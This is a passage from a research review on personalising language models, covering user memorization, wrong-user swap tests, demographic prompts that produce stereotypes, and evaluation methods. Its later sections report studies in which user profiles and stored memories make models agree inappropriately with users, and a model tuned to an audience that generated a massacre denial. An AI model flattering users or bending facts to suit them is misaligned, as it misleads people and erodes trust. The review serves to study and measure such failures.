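In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found clearer signs of memorization with a different kind of context. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict how individual raters would judge the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of a text. For raters in the training data, stating their age, gender, race and education improved predictions, but giving their ID number improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the ID didn't improve predictions further. For raters not in the training data, the attributes barely improved predictions over the text alone.

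The attributes seem to have substituted for the ID number. In the intimacy data, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a multiracial man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, so his attributes identify him just as an ID number would. The largest gains were for raters whose combination of attributes was unique, and raters with common combinations showed no consistent gain. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that people with rare profiles may also have had experiences that influence their ratings more. But this influence would help a model predict a new rater only if the model had learned from similar people.

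### What the news experiment cannot settle

The difference between seen and unseen users is uncertain. A person's own history outperformed a similar user's by 3.2 points for seen users and 0.65 points for unseen users. These advantages differ by about 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points by a rough calculation from their intervals. The models in this test also trained on half as many people, so they had less opportunity to learn how to use histories in general. The result is consistent with memorization but doesn't prove that it explains the whole advantage for seen users.

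The results for composites are similarly ambiguous. For seen users, a composite might do well because only topic matters, or because it resembles the user's own history closely enough for the model to recognise the user. The model can't recognise unseen users, but the intervals don't rule out a small benefit from the person's own writing. Romanova and colleagues also point out that their replacements don't separately control topic, style, coherence and preferences.

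Predicting preferences differs from labelling news. An article has one correct category, and the writer's history helps by showing what they usually cover. But two people can disagree about which of two responses is better without either being wrong, and the subjects someone has discussed may reveal little about whether they like brief answers. Topic could therefore matter less for predicting preferences, and the individual could matter more.

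The study's smaller tests don't suggest a larger role for the individual's own history. In a pilot on movie tagging, where the answer is somewhat closer to a personal judgment, accuracy for unseen users was 50.0% with their own histories, 50.1% with similar users' histories, 50.3% with composites and 49.6% with random users' histories. Hiding the history lowered accuracy to 45.1%, so having a history helped, but a random user's worked about as well as the user's own. The pilot used 692 questions and one training run. On four other LaMP tasks, including predicting product ratings and writing headlines, any advantage of the user's own history over a random one was no larger than the usual variation between runs.

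An earlier test of persuasion gave a different pattern. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025), in *PRIME*, used data from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and credit replies that change it. Their model predicts which replies a user will find persuasive, using a written profile of the user and a small set of extra weights trained on that user's past activity. The researchers replaced both with those of four other users, ranging from the most similar to a dissimilar one. Every replacement lowered performance, and similar users' profiles lowered it the most.

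Similar users' profiles did not do the least damage, as they should have if only topic mattered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who post about the same things can be persuaded by different arguments, so the model confidently applies the wrong preferences when given a similar user's profile. A dissimilar profile is less relevant to the question, so the model falls back on general knowledge.

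This is some evidence that a model can learn more about a person than their topics. But the forum has few active users, and the swap changed the model's weights as well as its context, so the result isn't directly comparable with the news test. The model also had training data for every user it was tested on. It still did better with a dissimilar user's profile than the model without personalisation did, so part of its gain didn't depend on having the right person's data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training to reason before answering.

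### When a swap changes almost nothing

The news and persuasion tests concern predictions, while Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, ran a wrong-user test on methods that choose among written responses. The task, drawn from Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews, is to explain why a product or business would suit a particular person. Qwen2.5-7B was given a summary of the user and generated 64 candidate explanations. Several methods then each picked one, including VPL, PAL, LoRe, GPO and Ma and colleagues' own small ranking network.

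They scored the chosen explanation by ROUGE-L, which measures how closely its word sequence matches a reference text the user wrote. A score of 1 means identical wording. On the Amazon data, the trained methods scored between 0.250 and 0.269. A SynthesizeMe judge, which chose almost at random, scored 0.196.

The researchers then gave each user someone else's fitted parameters or examples. This changed the score by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, about 1% of the gap between the best methods and the near-random judge. The methods had learned to recognise explanations that score well, but what they had learned about individual users added almost nothing to their scores. Posterior collapse could explain this for VPL, but not for LoRe and PAL, which have no encoder to collapse.

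Ma and colleagues attribute the result to how the candidates were written. All 64 were based on the right user's summary, so they were already personalised before any method chose among them. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a conditioned reward model would add little when the policy already has the same context. A direct test would be to generate the candidates from another person's summary and see whether the score falls.

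Another possible reason for the result is that the reference texts have much the same style for everyone, so a method can score well by learning that style and ignoring the user. ROUGE-L also measures only shared wording, so swapping users' parameters could make a method choose an explanation that suits the user less but overlaps with the reference just as much. The result therefore shows that the average score hardly depended on whose parameters the methods used, but not that the methods kept choosing the same explanations or that users would have noticed no difference.

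### Predicting the preferences of unseen users

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several of the same methods on real preference pairs. The pairs came from 1,287 people in PRISM and the 40 raters of Reddit summaries from the LoRe tests, with half of each group treated as unseen users. The table gives reward accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 random splits of the users. For the summaries, each training user supplied 100 choices and each unseen user 50.

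| Method | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Summaries, seen | Summaries, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned reward model | 64.3 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| PAL | 61.7 | 61.4 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe, finetuned | 64.3 | 64.5 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.8 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 69.0 |

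Seen and unseen users have nearly the same scores, but this is weak evidence that memorization isn't a problem with preference data. Most of these methods barely beat the unconditioned model even for seen users, so they had almost no gain to lose on unseen users. PRISM's users also had only about six conversations each, which leaves little to memorize.

These results for LoRe conflict with those of Bose and colleagues, who reported a ten-point gain over an unconditioned model on PRISM's unseen users. Here LoRe scored 1.1 points below the unconditioned model. On the summaries, its lead shrank from 6.2 points to 0.8, mostly because the unconditioned model was much stronger. A stronger baseline can't explain all of the change on PRISM, because LoRe's own accuracy was about eight points lower than before. Until someone finds the cause, the ten-point gain is weak evidence that a few choices reveal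 a person's taste.

Meta reward modelling is the method that Cai and colleagues propose. Like LoRe, it gives each user weights on shared reward functions, but it also learns a good starting point, w₀, for those weights. In training, it adjusts w₀ to each user i with a single step on a tenth of that user's choices:

w_i = w₀ − α · (gradient of user i's Bradley-Terry loss at w₀)

Here α is the step size. The method then tests w_i on the user's other choices and changes w₀ and the shared functions so that the single step works better. Users whose choices remain hard to predict get more weight.

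In the table, the method beats the unconditioned model by 0.7 points on PRISM's unseen users and by 1.2 on the summaries. Cai and colleagues also report gains of 1.0 and 1.8 points with embeddings from a newer reward model than most of the other methods use, so the smaller gains are the fairer comparison. Some of this gain could come from a starting point that suits all users better, and swapping weights between users would show how much.

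*P-GenRM* (2026) appears more successful with unseen users. Its 8B reward model was trained on PersonalRewardBench and then given short histories of new people from LaMP-QA, a collection of personal questions. Its rankings of six models' answers agreed more closely with a reference ranking than those of the far larger Qwen3-235B. However, language models produced the reference ranking by scoring each answer against a list of what the user wanted. Some answers are probably better for almost anyone, so high agreement doesn't by itself show that the reward model used the history.

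### Who benefits, and how much is chance

A method with high average accuracy can still serve some people badly. Cai and colleagues report that even their method was only 37.9% accurate for the worst-served tenth of unseen PRISM users, which is worse than random guessing. They conclude that hard-to-predict users need special attention in training.

Chance could produce a similar number. Suppose every user has ten test pairs and the model has a 65% chance of being right on each. The model serves everyone equally well, but its accuracy for the unluckiest tenth of users will average about 37%. To show that the model serves particular people badly, researchers would have to identify those people using one set of their choices and then test the model's accuracy on another set.

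Romanova and colleagues found some signs of real differences between users in their news test, but they didn't have enough data to say who benefited. A tenth of the users seemed to account for 51% of the total effect of the random swap. That doesn't show that a small minority gets most of the benefit, because each user had only about five test articles, and the effect was just as concentrated when the researchers simulated users who all responded to the swap in the same way.

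### How to run a sound evaluation

Romanova and colleagues provide a checklist for testing other systems. Applied to preference pairs, and extended to groups, it leads to this procedure:

1. Set some people aside before training, and report their results separately from those of people in the training data. For group context, hold out whole groups, and check that their members don't also appear in the training data under another label.

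2. Train a baseline on the same data with the same settings but without context. The gain over this baseline is the estimate of what context is worth. Report the effects of hiding or swapping the context separately, because they measure how much a trained model depends on it.

3. Keep the trained model fixed and swap in context from a random person, from someone with similar topics, and from a composite of several people. Choose these replacements without looking at the answer to the test question. Build them in more than one way, since the choice of similarity measure affects the result. With a different embedding model, the gap between a user's own history and a similar user's in the news test was 4.0 points instead of 3.6. It also helps to test a much simpler context, such as a list of topics.

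4. Where several people have judged the same two responses, test the model on pairs of people who disagreed. A model that ignores the person scores 50% on such pairs, so anything reliably above that must come from the context.

5. Report the gain over the baseline for each group, with its uncertainty. A positive average can include a group that the context harms. Small gains also need many people. If the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, distinguishing the 0.65-point advantage in the news test from zero would take roughly six times as many users, or about 2,000.

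## Demographic prompts: stereotypes and assumed opinions

A demographic prompt gives the model a label that many people share, and even a perfectly accurate description of a group can be a poor guide to its individual members. Suppose 60% of a group and 40% of everyone else prefer response A to response B, and the two populations are equal in size. A model that gives everyone A is right 50% of the time. A model that uses the label to give A to the group and B to everyone else is right 60% of the time, but it is still wrong for 40% of the group.

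Among 100 people, following the label changes the response for the 50 outside the group. This helps the 30 of them who prefer B but hurts the 20 who prefer A, who would have got the response they wanted from a model given no information about them.

If 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer A, the groups really do differ. A model exaggerates that difference if it acts as though 95% of the first group preferred A. A model with the correct figure can still go wrong by assuming that an individual member holds the majority view. Better data about the group would correct the exaggeration, but only evidence about the individual helps the 40% of members who disagree with the majority.

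### How CoMPosT defines caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a way to measure caricature in text that a model writes in someone else's voice, based on two criteria, individuation and exaggeration. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people with language models, reruns the test. It defines individuation as whether the persona's text is distinguishable from the model's default writing, and exaggeration as how strongly the text amplifies features that link the persona to the topic.

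If a model is asked to write about coffee as a 70-year-old, a good simulation would differ from the model's usual writing on coffee without making age the subject. The persona has had no effect if the text reads like the model's usual writing, and the model has produced a caricature if the text is mostly about being old.

GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalised groups were highly susceptible to caricature, and so were its texts on general, uncontroversial topics. General topics may have this effect because a model answering a question about coffee as a 70-year-old woman, for example, has little to write about her except her age. Both scores compare a model's texts with its other texts, so they don't show how real members of a group would write.

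### Nine ways to state an identity

The wording of a demographic prompt affects how stereotyped the model's output is. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine types of prompt, combining three ways of assigning the role with three ways of stating the identity. A prompt could address the model directly ("You are..."), ask it to think of a person, or continue an interview in which the person has already answered questions about race and gender. It could state the identity in ordinary words ("a Hispanic woman"), as entries on a form ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only through a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").

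The study tested five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and 32B, and Gemma 3 27B. The 15 groups combine five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. For each group and prompt, the models wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios. They also answered 100 questions from OpinionQA, the survey collection used to test GPO, as members of the eight groups it covers.

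Lutz and colleagues removed any identity words repeated from the prompt, then looked for signs of stereotyping in the remaining text. They counted marked words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas. They also trained a classifier to predict the group from the text, measured how much the texts within each group varied in meaning, and checked whether the model had switched from English to another language.

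Self-descriptions for nonbinary personas were less varied and had more marked words than those for men or women. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas did worse than other ethnic groups on both measures. Common marked words included "resilience" and "strength" for Black women, "petite" for Asian women, and "faith" for Middle Eastern personas. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other ethnic group. When prompted to think of a Hispanic person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English.

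Surnames and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models. They also narrowed the differences between groups. In Llama 3.3 70B's self-descriptions, the standard deviation of the marked-word count across groups was about 14 when a direct prompt stated the identity in ordinary words. In a regression, surnames lowered it by 5.9 and the interview format by 5.3. Both changes nearly eliminated switching into other languages, although Llama 3.1 8B still switched in 12.6% of Hispanic self-descriptions when the interview stated the identity in ordinary words.

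These text measures count any difference between groups as a fault. Lutz and colleagues justify this by arguing that race and gender alone don't distinguish how real people describe themselves. But they had no human self-descriptions for comparison, and a model that ignored the identity would score very well.

The survey questions provide a check because the groups' real answers to them differ. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, had an average distance of 0.13 from those answers, compared with 0.25 for random answers. When the prompt stated race and gender explicitly, the interview format lowered this model's distance to 0.12, from 0.14. With surnames, the distance was 0.14 in every format. The interview format therefore reduced stereotyping and improved accuracy, whereas surnames may have reduced stereotyping partly by giving the model a weaker clue to the person's group. For example, some surnames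 common among Black Americans led the models to describe people living in France.

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B matched the survey answers worse than random guessing did. Llama 3.3 70B often identified the majority opinion correctly, but 88% of the time it gave one option a probability above 99.9%. Such extreme probabilities can make a model less accurate than random guessing even when it picks the majority opinion. If a group splits 60/40, a model that gives the majority option 100% is off by 40 points, while one that gives each option 50% is off by 10.

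### What outsiders think a group would say

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared models' writing with people's. The study involved 3,200 participants and 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. Four models then answered from the same perspectives, giving 100 responses per identity and question.

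The researchers asked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures of similarity, such as shared wording and closeness in meaning. Each comparison applies one measure to one model's answers to one question. The table counts the comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

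| Identity | What life is like in American society (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Woman | – | 26 |

Chance alone would produce one or two such results in each column. The six measures use the same texts, so the comparisons aren't independent, but this dependence can't explain counts this high.

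Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text. People rarely mention their demographic identity when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people. In one example, GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision. It discussed being unable to see images of crowds at the border, whereas a person with impaired vision would presumably talk about immigration itself.

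This explanation implies that a name should work better than a label, because names often appear next to text that their owners wrote. With a few exceptions, names such as Darnell Pierre brought the models' answers for Black men and women closer to those the groups' members gave. Names helped less for White men and women. For Black personas, this result is stronger evidence for using names than a lower count of marked words, because it compares the models' answers with people's.

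The models also flattened groups, in that their 100 responses varied less than the members' responses on nearly every measure. The researchers sorted answers into five categories, such as how difficult life sounded, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's.

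Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting likely text, but this can't be the whole explanation. A model does best on this objective when its probabilities match the real frequencies, so ideal training on a 60/40 split would preserve it. Later tuning is another likely cause, since it can magnify a small majority, as in the first section's example.

The four models date from 2023, and some were small even then. Wang and colleagues argue that newer models will have the same problems as long as developers train them the same way. The 2025 results on self-descriptions support this prediction for flattening.

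### Real, exaggerated and invented differences

To show that a model exaggerates differences between groups, researchers need to know how much the groups really differ. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who judged how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. The ratings come from the dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled for the experiments on rater ID numbers. Occhipinti and colleagues recorded the probabilities that 23 open models gave to each of five possible ratings, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt.

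The table shows some average results for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point scale is 0.25.

| Task | Group in the prompt | Group's real difference from the average rating | Change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
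| Intimacy | Black | +0.048 | +0.030 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The real differences between groups' ratings are small. Black raters rated the comments about a fifth of a step on the scale more offensive than average, and the models exaggerated that difference by about half. The models also rated comments as more offensive when the prompt mentioned a woman, although women's ratings were almost exactly average. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but the models rated them as more polite when the prompt mentioned an Asian person.

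On average, profiles had almost no effect on how well instruction-tuned models matched people's ratings, but they improved the match with White raters and men and worsened it with Black and Asian raters and women. On offensiveness, telling a model to judge as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving 30% of the model's probability one step further from their ratings. The drop was largest for Black women, at 0.087.

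A profile can improve the match even if the model captures nothing specific to the group. Without a profile, the models gave the emails an average politeness rating of 0.38, while people gave them 0.58. Most profiles raised the models' rating, so the match improved. But only five of 11 profiles moved the rating in the direction the group actually differed, about what chance would produce. A version of the wrong-user test would detect this, since another group's label should improve the match by a similar amount.

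On intimacy, by contrast, the models' ratings moved in the right direction for Black raters, and by less than the real difference, but the match got worse. Occhipinti and colleagues explain that the profiles tended to push instruction-tuned models further from people's ratings on this task. A group adjustment can help only if the model already judges the text correctly.

The problem may come from instruction tuning rather than from demographic labels themselves. For 11 models, the study compared versions from before and after instruction tuning. In the untuned versions, profiles brought the model's ratings closer to those of each group. This held even when the researchers checked only whether the model's most likely rating was the group's most common one. The tuned versions judged texts better overall but were no better at reproducing the differences between groups. Larger models didn't use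 the profiles better than smaller ones.

### How much a label says about one person

Demographic attributes predict individual judgments only weakly. Orlikowski and colleagues found that attributes barely helped with new raters in their training experiments. They also added the attributes to the prompt of a Llama 3 8B model that had not been fine-tuned. This improved its score by about 3 points for politeness and made little difference or slightly lowered it on the other tasks. The 70B version did slightly better with attributes on three tasks and worse on two.

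Adding more demographic attributes to a prompt doesn't reliably improve agreement with human raters. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available attributes on five rating tasks with five small open models. Agreement was usually highest with zero to three attributes. For example, telling Mistral 7B a rater's political affiliation and whether they were LGBTQ raised its agreement on toxicity from 0.276 to 0.323, where 1 is perfect agreement. No model did as well with all eight attributes as with its best smaller set. On politeness, adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

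The comparison favours small sets, because the researchers report the best result for each number of attributes. Eight attributes form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so the best set of three has many more chances to score well by luck. *PHORECAST* (2025), which predicts how individuals react to public health campaigns, found that a fuller profile gave better predictions, but hiding seven of the fields lowered accuracy by only about 2%.

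Part of the difficulty is that models are wrong about the groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with simple statistical predictors on two large surveys. On the General Social Survey, a lookup based on demographics predicted 58.9% of individual answers and a logistic regression 62.2%. The best language model only matched the lookup. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, the models scored 13.9 to 21.8 points below the demographic baseline when they had to give a single answer. The statistical predictors used real answers from similar people, while the models had to rely on assumptions.

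Correcting those assumptions would not make a demographic label a precise guide to an individual. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) calibrated models on an American health survey until their estimates of population averages were unbiased. Predictions for individuals remained poor because the models could not distinguish between people with identical profiles, who differed in food preferences, cooking skills and income.

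Demographic information also does little to help predict which chatbot response a person will prefer. In the SynthesizeMe tests on PRISM, a demographic prompt gave only a small gain. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 PRISM participants. A model with no personal information ranked 65.8% of response pairs correctly. Adding people's demographics and their experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points (95% interval 0.26 to 0.85), while a better model of the average participant raised it by 1.11 points.

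### When a profile makes a model agree

Most of these tests ask a model to speak or judge as a member of a group. An assistant instead responds to a member, and it can make a different mistake by assuming what the user thinks and then agreeing. In the 60/40 example, 40% of members would get support for an opinion they don't hold. The other 60% do hold it, but agreeing with them may still be wrong.

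*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often 14 models inappropriately agreed with a user under different kinds of context. A one-paragraph profile placed just before the question raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points when it described the person the question was designed for. A profile of someone else barely changed the rate, so the effect depended on the profile's content.

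Old conversations that revealed a persona increased agreement even when the persona was someone else's, while a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced it. The profile had its largest effect just before the question, where many assistants insert a stored profile. Separating the profile from the question by 32,000 tokens weakened the effect.

Stored memories can have a similar effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement, and that context revealing more about the user led models to mirror the user's perspective. But memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it is bad at building them from conversations. If so, better memory could make sycophancy worse. GPT 5.1 also did not become more sycophantic with user context.

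Age and gender alone can also change a model's decisions, though usually not by much. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), models decided whether a person's own preference could take priority over a cultural norm. A Llama model allowed this 78.2% of the time without demographic details and 74.1% when given the people's age and gender. Some other models became more permissive. The choice of model affected the decisions more than the demographic details did.

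A higher rate of agreement alone doesn't show what the model is agreeing with. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, separates sycophancy about facts, where the model accepts a false statement that the user makes or implies; about memory, where it confirms something about the user that isn't in its records; and about values, where it endorses an exaggerated claim about what matters. The distinction matters because personalisation is meant to adapt to a user's values to some extent, but not to accept false statements.

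The experiments on profiles and memory show increased agreement, but not how often an identity label without a stated opinion changes a factual answer. Researchers could measure this by asking the same factual question with several labels and comparing the claims in the answers. They would also need to ask it without a label to check whether the model gets it wrong regardless.

### The case for using demographics anyway

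Without demographic information, a model gives minority groups a majority view by default rather than a neutral one. When given no profile, every instruction-tuned model that Occhipinti and colleagues tested matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and raters with college degrees better than those with less education. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving nearly a fifth of the model's probability by one step.

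The model can also use a label that the user has volunteered from the first conversation. In tests with simulated users, FSPO needed eight of a user's choices to do better than ordinary preference tuning, and many people won't make eight comparisons before asking for help. In the 60/40 example, the label adds ten points without requiring any comparisons from the user.

Demographic labels seem to work better when the model has learned from group members' own answers, as in Suh and colleagues' finetuning on survey responses. Training on such answers can correct exaggerated and invented differences between groups, which a better-worded prompt can only reduce.

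Developers often want varied simulated users, as in FSPO's training, and this doesn't require demographic labels. Wang and colleagues found that randomly chosen personas with details such as pets and favourite meals usually produced the widest range of answers. Personality types and star signs sometimes produced as much variety as race or gender, without suggesting that a person's identity determines their opinions.

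### Letting the person override the label

One remedy is to treat the demographic label as a starting guess that the user's own behaviour can quickly overturn. Suppose response A is detailed, response B is brief, and 60% of the user's group prefers A. The user has once picked a brief answer, which someone who prefers B is four times as likely to do. That choice divides the odds that she prefers A by four, from 1.5 to 0.375, and so lowers the probability from 60% to 27%. The model should therefore give her B.

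Exaggeration slows such corrections. If the model wrongly believes that 95% of the group prefers A, it starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favor of A. After one brief choice, it still gives A a probability of 83%, and after two, 54%. It doesn't switch to B until the third. People who differ from their group's stereotype would therefore have to correct the model more often than others.

Demographic labels add little when there is already good evidence about a person. *ExpertIVS* (2026) simulated individuals in 12 countries using written accounts of each person's values. Removing demographic details lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. That is probably close to the best case, because the accounts covered the same kind of values as the questions.

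Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. Their rankings of general qualities such as factuality and creativity did not predict the weight they gave length. Asking new users whether they want short or long answers may therefore be more useful than asking about their age or priorities. The improvement would still be modest, because such feedback raised prediction accuracy by only 0.13 points.

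### Consent and limits on what context may change

A service could ask for users' consent before using their demographic attributes, but a model can infer someone's ethnicity without being told. In the experiments on wording, a title and a surname were enough to change how models described a person, and most users give their names when they sign emails. Consent would therefore have to cover what the system infers as well as what people tell it, and users would need to be able to see and delete those inferences. Developers should also test the default model on the groups that users who decline belong to, since it suits some groups better than others.

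The other safeguard is to limit what context can affect. Tone, length, examples and reading level can reasonably follow the user's preferences. On questions of value, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* recommends that models recognise a user's political views but introduce other perspectives where appropriate, and give constructive advice instead of simply agreeing.

Facts need a stricter rule, under which context may change a factual answer only if it changes what is true for the person asking. For example, the right dose of a medicine can depend on age, and the right answer about a pension depends on the country. Whether and when a massacre happened doesn't depend on who is asking, yet a model aligned to Russian military bloggers generated a denial of the killings in Bucha.

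A conditioned reward model doesn't follow this rule automatically. One option is to split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y, c) = t(x, y) + s(x, y, c)

Here t scores accuracy without using the context, and s scores how well the response suits the user. For questions whose answer depends on the person, the relevant facts, such as age or country, would have to go into the prompt x. Adding the two scores lets a good fit outweigh inaccuracy. If an accurate draft leads by 2 on accuracy and a flattering but false draft leads by 3 on fit, the false draft's total is 1 higher. It is safer to reject drafts that fail an accuracy test and then use s to choose among the rest.

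Even that wouldn't catch selective emphasis. Two answers can contain only true statements and still leave a conservative and a liberal reader with opposite impressions. To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare the answers that different users get to the same question and check which facts each answer leaves out.
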